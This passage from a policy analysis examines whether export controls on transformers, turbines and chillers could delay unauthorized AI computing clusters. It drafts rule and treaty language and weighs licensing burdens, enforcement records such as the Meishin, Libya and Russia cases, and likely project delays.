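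China could also use the same authority against American AI companies. The United States has been importing more large Chinese transformers, and China's Export Control Law allows reciprocal measures against countries that China believes are abusing export controls. In December 2024, China banned dual-use exports to American military users and generally stopped exports of gallium and germanium to the United States. Those materials were already on its control list, so this wasn't a catch-all restriction, but it makes retaliation over power equipment plausible. For example, China could respond to an American restriction on chillers for Order A by restricting transformers for data centers in Texas.

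### International commitments

Supplier countries have agreed on some common standards for catch-alls. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which coordinates controls on missile exports, adopted one in 2003. Members agreed to require a license when they inform an exporter that unlisted goods may be for a system that delivers weapons of mass destruction. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a similar commitment in 2004, covering goods that may be for nuclear explosives.

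The Wassenaar Arrangement's 2003 statement on unlisted dual-use goods is the closest thing to a rule on military AI. Members agreed to require a license when they inform an exporter that goods bound for certain embargoed destinations may be for a military use. The embargo can be a UN Security Council one or a regional one that the member has accepted, even voluntarily. This could arguably include the EU's political embargo on China. But each member interprets "military end-use" under its own laws, so the statement doesn't remove the difficulties that Article 4 creates for transformers.

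As of December 2026, none of these commitments appears to list AI computing among the uses it covers. They would apply to a data center only if it supported weapons or the armed forces. Even then, the Wassenaar statement wouldn't cover Order B, because Malaysia isn't under an embargo.

Members of the groups also share information about exports they have refused, so that a buyer refused in one country can't just buy from another. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a member is supposed to consult the country that refused a listed item before approving essentially the same sale. For unlisted goods, the group only encourages members to share their refusals. The Wassenaar Arrangement is looser, because a member can approve a sale that another has refused without consulting it first. If METI blocked a Mitsubishi turbine for Order A, it could warn the British government about the buyer, but Britain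 could still approve the export of a Lincoln turbine.

Expanding these commitments would be difficult because the groups decide by consensus and Russia belongs to all three. China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Malaysia belongs to none. Smaller coalitions can move faster. In 2024, the United States, the UK, Japan and several other countries introduced closely matching controls on quantum computers without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement. They were able to do this by copying one another's technical thresholds. They would also have to agree on which data centers were unauthorized and share what they knew about the tenants to coordinate a catch-all for transformers.

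## Drafting a rule that reaches equipment for unauthorized clusters

The first government to write a rule on transformers, which others could then copy, would need to decide what equipment to cover, which data centers count, and what would require a seller to apply for a license. Much depends on how much power a cluster needs to reach a legal threshold, and that amount is surprisingly small.

### From computing power to megawatts

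The threshold in the US data center rule is 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. With a little more for cooling, each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, so 760 chips need about 1.1 megawatts. The 100-megawatt package in Orders A and B could power about 90 times that many chips, or closer to 100 times if cooling is excluded from both figures.

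Newer chips need less power for the same computing. Each of the 72 chips in an Nvidia GB200 rack has a TPP of about 40,000, so 300 chips reach the threshold. They fill a little over four racks and draw about 0.6 megawatts with cooling. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, one of its faster Vera Rubin racks has a combined TPP of roughly 10 to 14 million, depending on whether the figure for training models or for running them counts. One or two of these racks would cross the threshold on less than about half a megawatt.

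Scher and Thiergart report that chip performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the power needed for a fixed amount of computing halves every 18 months. A rule that used 1.1 megawatts as a stand-in for 12,000,000 TPP would soon miss many of the clusters it was meant to cover.

A site at the 1.1-megawatt threshold needs one ordinary 2.5 MVA transformer, running at less than half its capacity. A 10 MVA transformer can supply about nine times the threshold, and a 50 MVA high-voltage transformer about 45 times. An order for a large transformer can therefore indicate a big site, but a cluster near the threshold doesn't need one.

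Cooling equipment has the same limitation, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares ways of detecting hidden clusters. A 10-megawatt site with about 10,000 H100s typically has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square meters. A 1-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and a 0.1-megawatt cluster fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

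The 10-megawatt dividing line is based on one analysis of satellite images, in which a classifier found every data center above that size and missed four smaller ones. The type of cooling is also an imperfect clue, because the huge site in Abilene uses air-cooled chillers. But both a row of 50 chillers and an order for that many are easy to notice, whatever their type.

### What equipment to name

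A rule could cover any item bound for an unauthorized cluster, as the US control on advanced chip factories covers any item bound for them. Exporters couldn't escape it by redesigning a product or packing switchgear and pumps into a prefabricated room. But it would also cover door locks and canteen ovens, and every supplier to the building trade would have to consider whether its products were going to an unauthorized cluster. Limiting the rule to equipment that supplies electricity to the servers or removes heat from them would avoid most of these problems, while still covering products the drafters hadn't thought of.

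Customs codes would be easier to apply, because exporters already put them on their paperwork and a customs officer can hold a shipment by code without understanding data centers. The records could also help with detection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests using customs data to track key components for large AI facilities. Transformers above 10 MVA have their own code, but chillers generally share theirs with other refrigeration machinery, so the codes would identify large transformers more precisely than chillers.

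A minimum size would exempt most small buyers, but if it applied to each unit, a developer could avoid the rule by ordering four 9 MVA transformers instead of one of 36 MVA. Counting the total capacity ordered for a site would prevent that. It would also treat 60 ordinary chillers as the cooling plant for a very large building. The drafters could still use codes to tell customs officers which shipments to look at.

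### Which data centers count

A threshold in TPP would match the American chip rule and measure what governments are worried about. But a chiller company would have to guess the chip model to calculate TPP, and confusing an H100 with a GB200 would put the result off by nearly a factor of two.

A threshold in megawatts is easier to apply, since suppliers of the main equipment need to know the electrical or heat load anyway. But a lawful cloud company's building can have the same load as one full of smuggled chips. The second lacks a permit, and a supplier can't look up whether a building has one.

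Combining the last two tests would solve much of this. Only buyers equipping sites above a certain size would have to show a permit, and a sale to one of them without a permit would need a license. A chiller company would have to ask for a permit number and confirm it with BIS when supplying a 100-megawatt site, but not a 1-megawatt building. With a cutoff of 10 megawatts, however, a cluster of about 7,000 H100s could stay just below the cutoff despite having more than nine times the computing power in the American threshold.

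The rule needs a separate provision for shared buildings. If a Chinese company rented one-hundredth of Order B's data center, the building would be at about the TPP threshold. Requiring a license for every chiller would then affect the customers using the other 99 percent of the building. The drafters could apply the rule only if unauthorized users had, say, at least a tenth of the capacity, but those users could then run thousands of chips in a 100-megawatt building without triggering it.

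### Getting the buyer to answer

A rule based on knowledge places little burden on lawful buyers, and inform letters suit sites the government already has intelligence about. Much more often, neither the seller nor the government knows who the tenant is. A required certificate would help in those cases because the buyer would have to identify the tenant before the sale.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already asks for something similar from companies that want to sell certain AI chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an applicant for case-by-case review must list remote users located or headquartered in China and seven other places. It must also state the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and peak power consumption, the two numbers an official needs to convert a site's megawatts into computing power. BIS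 says it will routinely check the certifications.

An equipment certificate could be shorter. It might list the site's address and planned capacity, the operator's ultimate parent, the tenants and their parents, and any chip license the site needed. The buyer would also promise to report changes until the supplier had delivered everything.

This promise would matter most in Order B. The Malaysian developer could still truthfully write at first that it had no tenant, but once it signed the lease, it would have to tell the chiller company, which could then hold the remaining shipments. A dishonest developer might say nothing, but BIS could use the written promise against it, and the developer would risk losing access to American equipment for its other projects.

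However, every developer of a large site would have to reveal the names of its confidential customers to its suppliers. Sending the names directly to the licensing authority would reduce that problem, because the supplier would receive only a reference number and an answer.

### Places, exemptions and spare parts

A rule for exports to China would cover Order A but miss Order B. Adding the five countries where BIS sees a high risk of chip diversion would cover Malaysia, but the next developer could build in a country not on the list. A worldwide rule would close that gap but add paperwork for data centers in France and Japan. The drafters could exempt those countries from the certificate but still require a license when a seller knows that a site there is unauthorized.

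Hospitals wouldn't need much of an exemption if the rule covered only equipment for data centers. But a hospital's 2-megawatt generator could still be resold and end up at a cluster. Restricting resale would deal with that better than making hospitals apply for licenses.

Ordinary grid equipment is harder to exempt. If the rule excluded utilities' transformers, a developer could avoid it by having the utility buy its substation. Exempting power plants would leave the same gap for gas turbines when another company owns the plant, as with the plant for Meta in Ohio. The rule could instead exempt equipment unless a single unauthorized data center was due to take more than half of its output. A transformer serving a town would then be exempt even if a cluster was among the customers.

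Safety repairs are another problem, because a repair that protects workers can also put a cluster back in service. For example, a failed circuit breaker may cause a fire, but replacing it also restores power to the servers. The exemption could allow whatever a technician needs to shut equipment down safely, contain a leak or protect people nearby. It could also allow replacement parts that don't increase the site's capacity, if the supplier reports the work within a few days. Refusing these parts would put more pressure on the operator, but it might also encourage improvised repairs to high-voltage equipment.

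A rule on spare parts would give the government some influence after the equipment is delivered. It would affect gas turbines more than transformers, which can run for years with little support from their makers. The drafters could therefore cover major turbine parts and leave out filters, seals and fuses. A broad ban on parts would also hurt lawful sales, because a developer who feared losing service later might buy from a Chinese manufacturer instead.

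### How many lawful orders would wait

Suppose the United States, the EU, Japan and South Korea together export 4,000 transformers above 10 MVA a year. This figure and the other inputs below are assumptions, not trade statistics.

| Step | Assumption | Orders a year |
|---|---|---|
| All large transformers | 4,000 units, two to an order | 2,000 |
| For data centers | 10 percent of orders | 200 |
| For unauthorized clusters | 5 percent of data center orders | 10 |

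Requiring a license for every large transformer would delay 199 lawful orders for each unlawful one. Requiring one only for transformers going to data centers would delay 19. These ratios are very sensitive to the share of data center orders assumed to be for unauthorized clusters. If that share were 1 percent instead of 5, the ratios would rise to 999 for all large transformers and 99 for those going to data centers.

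The figure of 200 data center orders is plausible. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. If that number grew by a fifth each year, developers would open roughly 70 to 270 such sites annually, though not all of them would import their transformers. Pilz and Heim also estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts. At the same growth rate, developers would open 2,000 to 6,000 of these a year, which is a strong practical reason not to set the cutoff that low.

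Transformers are only one part of a data center. If each of 200 sites placed 20 export orders for everything from switchgear to pumps, the licensing offices would receive 4,000 applications a year, not counting those for spare parts. By comparison, BIS expected its January 2026 chip rule to add only 100 applications a year.

BIS's application system is much bigger than that. The agency's paperwork estimates in the Federal Register (2024) imply about 68,000 submissions a year, including requests to classify products. But they assume a company needs 29.4 minutes to complete a form, and an official would need far longer to find out who really controls a tenant in Singapore.

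Waiting for a license wouldn't always delay the data center. A large transformer takes more than a year to build, so BIS could finish a 90-day review before it was ready. The same review would delay a generator that a distributor has in stock and could otherwise ship that week. The drafters could therefore allow companies to apply when they sign a contract, and focus the rule on equipment with long delivery times.

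### What published proposals include

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and sorted their policies into categories. These include export controls on chips and chip factory equipment, but not on power or cooling equipment. Most of the proposals mention electricity, but as a way to find data centers rather than stop them.

One of the eight comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit groups of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored facilities. To find existing chips, governments would combine power monitoring with supply chain records, inspections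 and intelligence. In the paper's summary of the agreement, the export controls cover chips and the inputs for making them.

Baker and colleagues come closer to an equipment rule in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They suggest that suppliers' public statements and confidential documents could help reveal hidden AI data centers, because these sites contain many specialized components besides chips. Under their proposal, a chiller company would be a source of information but could still make the sale.

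Governments have good reason to concentrate on chips, because only a few companies control the key steps in making them. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Transformers and chillers come from many more factories. A government that could track every new AI chip would have little need to track power and cooling equipment.

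An equipment rule would be more useful against chips that are already missing. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities containing only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it had traced most of the others to a company. They estimate that on the order of a million could remain unaccounted for. Someone who gathered 100,000 of those chips in one place would still need 140 megawatts of electricity and equipment to handle it. Satellites can often find a site of that size, but the transformer order may come a year or more before the site opens.

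The proposed limits vary so widely that equipment controls would suit some and be useless for others. The table includes two more proposals from the same comparison, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Its figures are based on an H100 performing 10^15 operations a second and drawing 1.4 kilowatts.

| Limit | Equivalent in H100s | Power | Transformers needed |
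|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 16 | 22 kilowatts | None beyond an ordinary building's supply |
| Miotti and colleagues, licensing | 100 | 0.14 MW | One small unit, perhaps shared |
| US data center rule | 760 | 1.1 MW | One medium-voltage unit |
| Aguirre, licensing | 1,000 | 1.4 MW | One medium-voltage unit |
| Miotti and colleagues, prohibition | 10,000 | 14 MW | Five or six medium-voltage units |
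| Aguirre, prohibition | 100,000 | 140 MW | Two or three high-voltage units and 50 to 60 medium-voltage ones |

Equipment controls could support the two prohibitions, but they couldn't enforce a limit of 16 chips, because 16 chips use only about as much power as a few homes with their ovens and heaters on.

### Approving sites in advance

A government can approve good sites instead of looking for bad ones. BIS tried this for chips in October 2024 with its Data Center Validated End User program. According to the Federal Register, an operator had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers, describe its security, and explain how much computing power its different users needed. Its national government also had to give assurances to the United States. A committee from several US departments then decided whether to approve the site.

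Exporters could ship listed items to an approved data center without a license for each shipment. In return, the operator had to allow inspections and report twice a year on its chips, its customers and what those customers were doing. BIS could also limit how much computing power the operator provided to countries of concern. BIS expected ten applications for approval.

The published list of approved operators and locations would be the most useful feature for a chiller company, which could check an address in a few minutes without asking about tenants. If approved sites accounted for 80 percent of the lawful data center orders in the estimate above, only 38 of the 190 would still need individual review. Reviews would then cover about four lawful orders for each unlawful one, down from 19.

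The program couldn't do this by itself because it covered only items on the Commerce Control List, and operators had no reason to seek permission for transformers they could already buy freely. A pre-approval program for power and cooling equipment would also need a license requirement for that equipment. Order A would be ineligible under the 2024 terms, which excluded Country Group D:5. Order B's operator could apply, but BIS might approve the application only if the operator gave up its Chinese tenant, and Malaysia might refuse to give assurances on those terms.

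Pre-approval also favors large companies that can afford the process. The later guidelines in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* call for a credible plan or a track record of meeting security standards at large data centers. A new operator would have to rely on a plan because it lacks the dozens of working sites that an established cloud company could cite.

BIS later divided the program into universal and national approvals. According to a notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES*, applicants for national approval had to own their computing capacity. The guidelines were still in the eCFR in July 2026, but the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the November rule removed the data center framework. The original program predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS could revive it without restoring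 the per-country chip limits.

### An amendment to the US data center rule

The shortest draft would add "any item subject to the EAR" to section 744.24. That would cover American chillers for Order B, and probably for Order A too, since the Bureau of Industry and Security says the control applies to data centers "wherever located".

These few words would have some odd results. A data center with a license for its chips would still need licenses for its pumps. Because the EAR treats a change of use as a transfer, a Malaysian landlord might need permission to keep using chillers it had installed years earlier. A more careful version could read:

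> A license is required to export, reexport or transfer any item subject to the EAR if you know that it will supply electricity to, or remove heat from, a data center of 10 megawatts or more that lacks a license required by this section. This paragraph does not apply to equipment already installed at the site.

BIS could add a certificate for sites above 10 megawatts and exempt approved operators. It would also have to decide whether American parts in foreign machines count, as they do for chips under this section. If they did, the Swedish turbine with 40 percent American content could need a license. European manufacturers would then have a reason to replace those parts, so the rule might reach fewer foreign machines over time.

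Commenters can propose such a change now. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027. BIS could also act without waiting for comments, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts it from the usual requirement to propose a rule first.

### A Swedish or German measure under Article 9

Because Article 9 requires a public security or human rights reason, the safest draft would name military and intelligence users. Sweden, for example, could adopt this text:

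> An exporter must obtain a license for a gas turbine above 5 megawatts, a transformer above 10 MVA or a chiller above 1 megawatt if it knows, has grounds to suspect or has been informed by the authority that the item is for a data center of 10 megawatts or more that will serve the armed forces or intelligence services of a country named in the annex.

This would cover the Swedish turbine regardless of its American content, and it wouldn't depend on whether China was under an arms embargo. It could apply to Order B if the tenant worked for the Chinese army. It wouldn't cover equipment for an ordinary commercial cluster, even one full of smuggled chips.

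Sweden could add a second ground for clusters that violated an international agreement. This ground would have no effect until such an agreement existed, but Swedish exporters could begin collecting the necessary information before then. Publishing the measure as a license requirement would also let other member states rely on it under Article 10.

The size limits in this draft apply to single units, which makes them easy to check but open to evasion with smaller machines. A sentence applying the limits to the total equipment ordered for one site would close that gap. The exporter would then have to ask what the developer was buying from other companies.

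### A treaty clause on undeclared clusters

An international agreement could replace national definitions of "unauthorized" with a shared register. Each data center above a certain size would have a declaration number, and suppliers would check it before shipping. The clause could read:

> Each Party shall prohibit its companies from supplying listed power or cooling equipment, at home or abroad, to any data center of 10 megawatts or more that has no valid declaration number. Each Party shall report to the Secretariat deliveries to declared data centers, with their capacity.

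The rule has to cover domestic supply as well as exports, because an export ban wouldn't stop a Chinese company from supplying a secret data center in China. The United States would have to accept the same rule for its own manufacturers and sites.

Delivery reports could also reveal a false declaration. If a site had declared 20 megawatts but received chillers for 100, inspectors would have a reason to visit. The extra chillers might be spares or meant for a later building, so the mismatch would justify questions rather than an immediate penalty.

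The drafts would have quite different effects on three pieces of equipment for Order B if its data center lacked a required permit or declaration.

| Draft | American chiller | Swedish turbine | Chinese transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US amendment | License needed if the seller knows | Only if American parts count and exceed the limit | Usually outside the rule |
| Swedish measure | Outside the rule if shipped from the US | License needed if the tenant serves a named military or intelligence user | Outside the rule |
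| Treaty clause | Prohibited if the US is a party | Prohibited if Sweden is a party | Prohibited if China is a party |

Of the drafts, only the treaty would reliably cover the Chinese transformer, but it would also require the most political agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. These could include reports on large transformers and turbines, which governments could begin exchanging before they agreed on which data centers to prohibit.

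## What catch-all controls have achieved, and whether this one would delay a cluster

All of these drafts would depend on officials to enforce them, and refusing an export license would matter only if it delayed the data center. Governments have used catch-all controls for more than 30 years, but there is little public evidence on how well officials enforce them or whether refusals delay projects.

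### Licenses granted and refused

The EU publishes some of the most detailed figures on catch-all licensing. The national returns in the European Commission's data for 2024 add up to 161 licenses for unlisted items, worth about €263 million. Member states granted 18,549 individual export licenses that year, about 115 for every catch-all license.

France and Slovakia account for three-quarters of the value. Czechia granted 48 of the licenses, Latvia 22 and Germany none, although Germany granted more individual export licenses than any other member state. Germany may have granted none because BAFA sent few notices, because it refused every application or because exporters dropped the sales. BAFA could also have recorded some cases under another heading.

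The figures for refusals are harder to use because they do not separate catch-all cases from the rest. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives a total of 487 refusals, worth €0.2 billion. The refusal rate among the catch-all applications that member states decided could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 487 involved unlisted items, to 75 percent, if all of them did.

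Neither count includes sales that exporters abandoned after a phone call from the authorities or that buyers never attempted, so the counts do not measure how many sales a catch-all deterred.

Member states issued 223 licenses under their own national control measures, more than they issued under the catch-all. Spain and France issued nearly all of them. They were worth almost €3 billion, 11 times as much as the catch-all licenses. National measures usually name particular goods, so exporters can tell when they apply. The comparison is rough because the goods differ, but it suggests that a Swedish measure naming turbines and transformers would produce more applications than Article 4 does.

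### Uneven enforcement

SIPRI says EU member states differ in their political will and technical capacity to enforce export controls. The law also varies, and Wikborg Rein, a law firm, concludes from the 2026 overview of national measures that the EU system is "not, in practice, uniform". The Official Journal of the European Union lists the suspicion test for two of Belgium's three regions, Flanders and Wallonia, but not for Brussels.

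*The Dual-Use Export Control Policy Review* (Bauer and Bromley, 2016) found that EU member states shared information about the licenses they refused, but little about those they granted or the violations they prevented. An Austrian official could learn that Germany had refused a license to export a transformer, but probably not that two German companies had dropped similar orders. The EU has since expanded its data sharing, though much of the sharing about national control lists is voluntary.

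In 2024 the member states together had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff administering dual-use controls, an average of about 15 each. They reported 270 infringements, up from 192 the year before, and 144 penalties, up from 122. The increases could reflect more violations or better detection.

### What BIS can check abroad

BIS uses end-use checks to find out whether goods went where the exporter said they would. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General divides them into checks before BIS issues a license and verifications after shipment. BIS has typically completed about 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year across all kinds of controlled items.

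BIS had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025 (Axios, 2025) and 25 enforcement officials abroad by July 2026. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress, BIS head Kessler (2026) described enforcement resources as "spread too thin" and requested 65 overseas officials. He also wanted to expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the bureau as a whole had already grown from 403 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in fiscal year 2024, and that it had no long-term plan for its workforce.

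BIS made few checks along the trade routes to Russia. B4Ukraine's *EU Technology-Trade Sanctions on Russia*, a report by a coalition of campaign groups, cites a congressional investigation that found that BIS had only 11 staff to check for diversion. In 2022 and 2023, they made five checks in Armenia, which BIS had publicly identified as a diversion hub, and none in Georgia. Exports to the two countries from the four largest American chip companies had more than doubled in 2022.

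Power and cooling equipment is easier to find than chips. An official could confirm in one visit that there were 60 chillers behind a building in Malaysia, and satellite images might also confirm it. But neither the visit nor the images would show who was renting the servers. To visit the site for Order A, BIS would also need the Chinese government's cooperation.

Penalty totals are a poor guide to how many violations BIS catches, because a few big cases can change them substantially. Kessler reports that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. A single settlement in 2026, with Applied Materials, was worth more than three-quarters of the 2025 total.

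### Power supplies for North Korea and Libya

In April 2003, Hong Kong customs officers seized three direct-current power supplies from a ship traveling from Japan to Thailand. Meishin, a Tokyo trading company, was sending them to North Korea. The units weren't on Japan's control list, but an enrichment plant could use them.

Japan had introduced its catch-all a year earlier, and METI had already told Meishin that it needed a license to send such equipment to North Korea. Meishin shipped it through Thailand without one. Japanese officials found out and asked Hong Kong to intercept the cargo, and a Japanese court later convicted the company's president. METI's notice didn't deter the company, but it made the shipment illegal, which gave Japan grounds to ask another government to stop it.

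Libya was more successful. Its secret centrifuge program bought equipment through the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer. Workshops in Turkey imported electrical parts from Europe and assembled them into centrifuge motors and power supplies. The network then sent these to Libya through Dubai with false end-user certificates.

The EU's catch-all already covered unlisted parts for nuclear weapons. But a European supplier saw an order from a Turkish electrical company, an ordinary customer in a friendly country, and no European authority appears to have warned the suppliers in time. The network's work in Turkey became public only around the time Libya gave up its weapons program in December 2003.

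To a chiller company, Order B would look much like the Turkish orders, except that its Malaysian customer is a real data center developer and wouldn't need to forge anything. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, especially since governments may not disclose the shipments they stop.

### Why the Russia controls turned to customs codes

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the EU banned exports of energy equipment to the peninsula. Siemens sold four large gas turbines for a power plant at Taman, on the Russian mainland, under a contract that barred their use in Crimea. In 2017 the turbines were found in Crimea. Siemens sued in Moscow to recover them and lost, and the Crimean plants that used them began operating in 2018, about a year behind schedule.

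The EU's catch-all for military goods was weak in a different way, because it depended on what exporters knew. B4Ukraine describes a European company that supplied satellite antennas and positioning modules to a Russian distributor. The company learned in 2019 that its products had repeatedly turned up in Russian military drones, but it kept shipping to the distributor for two more years. A machine tool company sold to a Russian partner from 2014 until July 2022, although the partner's public contracts for those tools were all with weapons producers under EU sanctions. External lawyers who reviewed these and similar cases thought many of the exporters could have avoided triggering a license requirement, because the requirement depended on whether they were aware of a military use, and the law didn't make them investigate.

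The B4Ukraine coalition wants the EU to lower the knowledge threshold and require sellers to carry out checks. It isn't a neutral judge of its own proposals, but the enforcement record at least partly supports its diagnosis. Authorities in the EU, the UK and Switzerland had announced over 2,000 sanctions investigations by April 2024, but journalists counted only eight prison sentences for Russia-related offenses since 2022. Prosecutors in Stuttgart closed 44 of 52 cases, often because they couldn't show intent. Limited staff and expertise may explain some of the other failures.

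After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, governments began to use customs codes to ban exports of broad classes of industrial goods or require licenses for them. In May 2023, BIS extended its industrial controls for Russia to three entire chapters of the tariff schedule, which include transformers, gas turbines, switchgear and chillers. An American company needs a license to sell any of these to Russia, whatever it knows about the buyer, and a customs officer can check the code without having to prove what anyone knew.

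Sanctions lists based on customs codes also leave gaps. B4Ukraine traces a 2022 shipment of machine tool parts from Italy to a sanctioned Russian supplier. Only one of the several codes in the paperwork was on the EU's sanctions lists at the time. The EU later added another, for low-voltage switchboards, but B4Ukraine found that the EU had never listed a third, which generally covers chillers. Goods also reached Russia through other countries. In early 2024, the Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10 percent below their level before the invasion.

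The Russian experience is a strong argument against relying on sellers' knowledge alone. But governments could control exports to Russia by whole tariff chapters because they wanted to cut off most of its industry. Applying the same list to Malaysia would block transformers meant for its towns, and applying it to China would be close to a trade embargo. A rule for data centers would still need the size threshold and the certificate.

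### When a refusal causes a delay

Refusing one machine delays the site only if its replacement arrives after the site needs it:

**delay = month of refusal + months to get a replacement − month the site needs it**

If the result is negative, there is no delay.

Delivery times are long outside China. Wood Mackenzie put the average for large power transformers in the United States at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, in the second quarter of 2025. GE Vernova ended 2025 with roughly 80 gigawatts of gas turbines on order or reserved, about four years of production at its planned rate of about 20 gigawatts a year. The smaller turbines in Orders A and B typically take one to three years to arrive.

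Suppose Order B's developer orders a European transformer that will arrive in month 30, exactly when the site needs it. Suppose also that a Chinese replacement would take 12 months, including design and shipping.

| Refusal | Chinese replacement (12 months) | Replacement from elsewhere (30 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | No delay | 3 months late |
| Month 28 | 10 months late | 28 months late |

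Officials therefore have about two years to find out who the tenant is, far more than the 90 days BIS allows for a license review. They also have a reason to act late, because a refusal in month 28 does much more damage than an earlier one. But a government that waited would leave the manufacturer with a custom-built transformer it might struggle to resell. Other companies would soon either refuse orders from developers who wouldn't name their tenants, which might help enforcement, or stop bidding in Malaysia.

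A developer who can get a Chinese transformer in 12 months already has a good reason not to wait 30 months for a European one. Those who still choose the European unit may want its reliability or service, or may have lenders who insist on it. A developer who expects trouble getting a permit would probably go to a Chinese factory first.

### What could replace the turbines

A refused turbine is easier to replace than its four-year backlog suggests, because the servers only need electricity.

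In China, the grid is the obvious substitute for the turbines. The country had more than 3,300 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of 2024 and had added over 400 gigawatts that year, much of it solar and wind. Order A's site needs 0.136 gigawatts. The local grid connection might still take time, but the turbines were only meant to supply power until it was ready. Malaysia's power system is much smaller than China's, and many more data centers are waiting for power there than in the past, but the national utility has offered data centers a fast-track connection in about a year.

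The operator could also use gas or diesel engines. Chinese companies make them in sizes of a few megawatts, so 30 to 60 could power the whole site. A desperate operator could also run most of the load on the backup generators in the order. Running 136 megawatts on diesel would burn roughly 800,000 liters of fuel a day, and standby engines aren't built for continuous use, but a company with 80,000 idle AI chips might accept that for several months.

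Fuel cells can be ready within months, but Bloom Energy, a leading supplier, is American. A buyer who couldn't get an American turbine probably couldn't get American fuel cells either, at least if the rule covered everything that supplies power to the servers.

Solar panels and batteries would come mainly from China and need no fuel. Supplying a steady 136 megawatts in Malaysia's climate would take about 800 megawatts of panels, covering roughly eight square kilometers, and at least 2,200 megawatt-hours of batteries to get through an ordinary night. Cloudy weeks would also require engines or the grid. Solar is therefore a plausible supplement but an awkward way to power the whole site quickly.

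None of these replaces the high-voltage transformer if the site draws its power from the grid. Chinese supply matters most there.

### Delay estimates for Orders A and B

These estimates are rough and assume that the United States, the EU, Japan and South Korea all refuse to supply the site and that the developer hasn't already arranged a backup supplier.

| Refusal | Order A (China) | Order B (Malaysia) |
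|---|---|---|
| Early, with Chinese equipment available | None | 0–3 months |
| Just before shipment, with Chinese equipment available | 3–9 months | 6–12 months |
| At any stage, with China refusing too | Open-ended, if China enforces the rule at home | Open-ended, until the buyer finds used or smuggled equipment |

Order A's buyer could get a domestic transformer, and a Chinese utility might have a spare. Order B's developer would have to redesign connections, get the utility's approval for a new unit and perhaps renegotiate with its lenders. The site might open in stages, since one working transformer could power half of it.

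The average effect would be smaller than the table suggests, because officials won't catch every order. If they caught one in five orders like Order B just before shipment and delayed each by nine months, the average delay across all such orders would be less than two months. For orders like Order A, the average delay would be close to zero, since most Chinese buyers would use Chinese equipment from the start.

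A delay also sets a developer back less if it hasn't bought its chips yet. If performance per watt improves 1.6-fold a year, the rate used earlier, a 100-megawatt site that opened ten months late with newer chips could have almost 50 percent more computing power. A developer with smuggled chips already in a warehouse would not get this gain, and its chips would age during the delay.

A control on equipment could therefore occasionally cause a serious delay at a site like Order B's, but it couldn't hold back China's own data centers unless China took part. The control might still be worthwhile for Order B if it helped officials find an unauthorized cluster before the chips arrived.

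### What the control would cost

The equipment for a 100-megawatt site might be worth several hundred million dollars. Losing such an order would hurt less now than in normal times, because a turbine company with a four-year backlog can give the production slot to the next customer. This holds for turbines only while the backlog lasts. It applies less to a finished transformer built for a Malaysian substation, and even less to chiller companies with capacity to spare.

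The control would harm lawful projects mainly by delaying them. Bauer and Bromley found that companies worried more about processing times than refusals. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS processed license applications more slowly on average in 2025 and the first half of 2026, so it is poorly placed to handle the thousands of new applications this rule could bring. If companies could apply when they sign a contract, most of the wait for custom-built equipment would overlap with the time needed to build it, but generators sold from stock would still be delayed.

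Some buyers would move to other suppliers for good. After the United States tightened controls on satellites in the late 1990s, a European manufacturer began selling satellites without controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched some of those satellites. European turbine makers could also stop using controlled American parts, and Chinese transformer companies would gain customers in Southeast Asia. Supporters of a control can point out that long delivery times are already driving buyers to China. The additional loss of sales would probably be small if refusals were rare, but even lawful buyers might pay to avoid the risk of being refused.

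Retaliation is the most serious risk. After BIS issued the Affiliates Rule in September 2025, China announced broad controls on rare earths, and both governments then suspended their measures. Turbine manufacturers are directly exposed because the ceramic that protects their hottest blades contains yttrium, a rare earth whose supply China dominates. A shortage could delay power plants across the United States and Europe, and Order A's buyer could still avoid the control by buying from TBEA.

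A government could lower that risk by refusing only clusters with a military user, or sites that violated an agreement China had joined. For an ordinary commercial cluster in China, the likely delay is too short to justify the risk. The case for refusal is stronger for Order B, where a well-timed refusal might delay the developer by most of a year, but China may see little difference between a measure against its companies in Malaysia and one against them at home.
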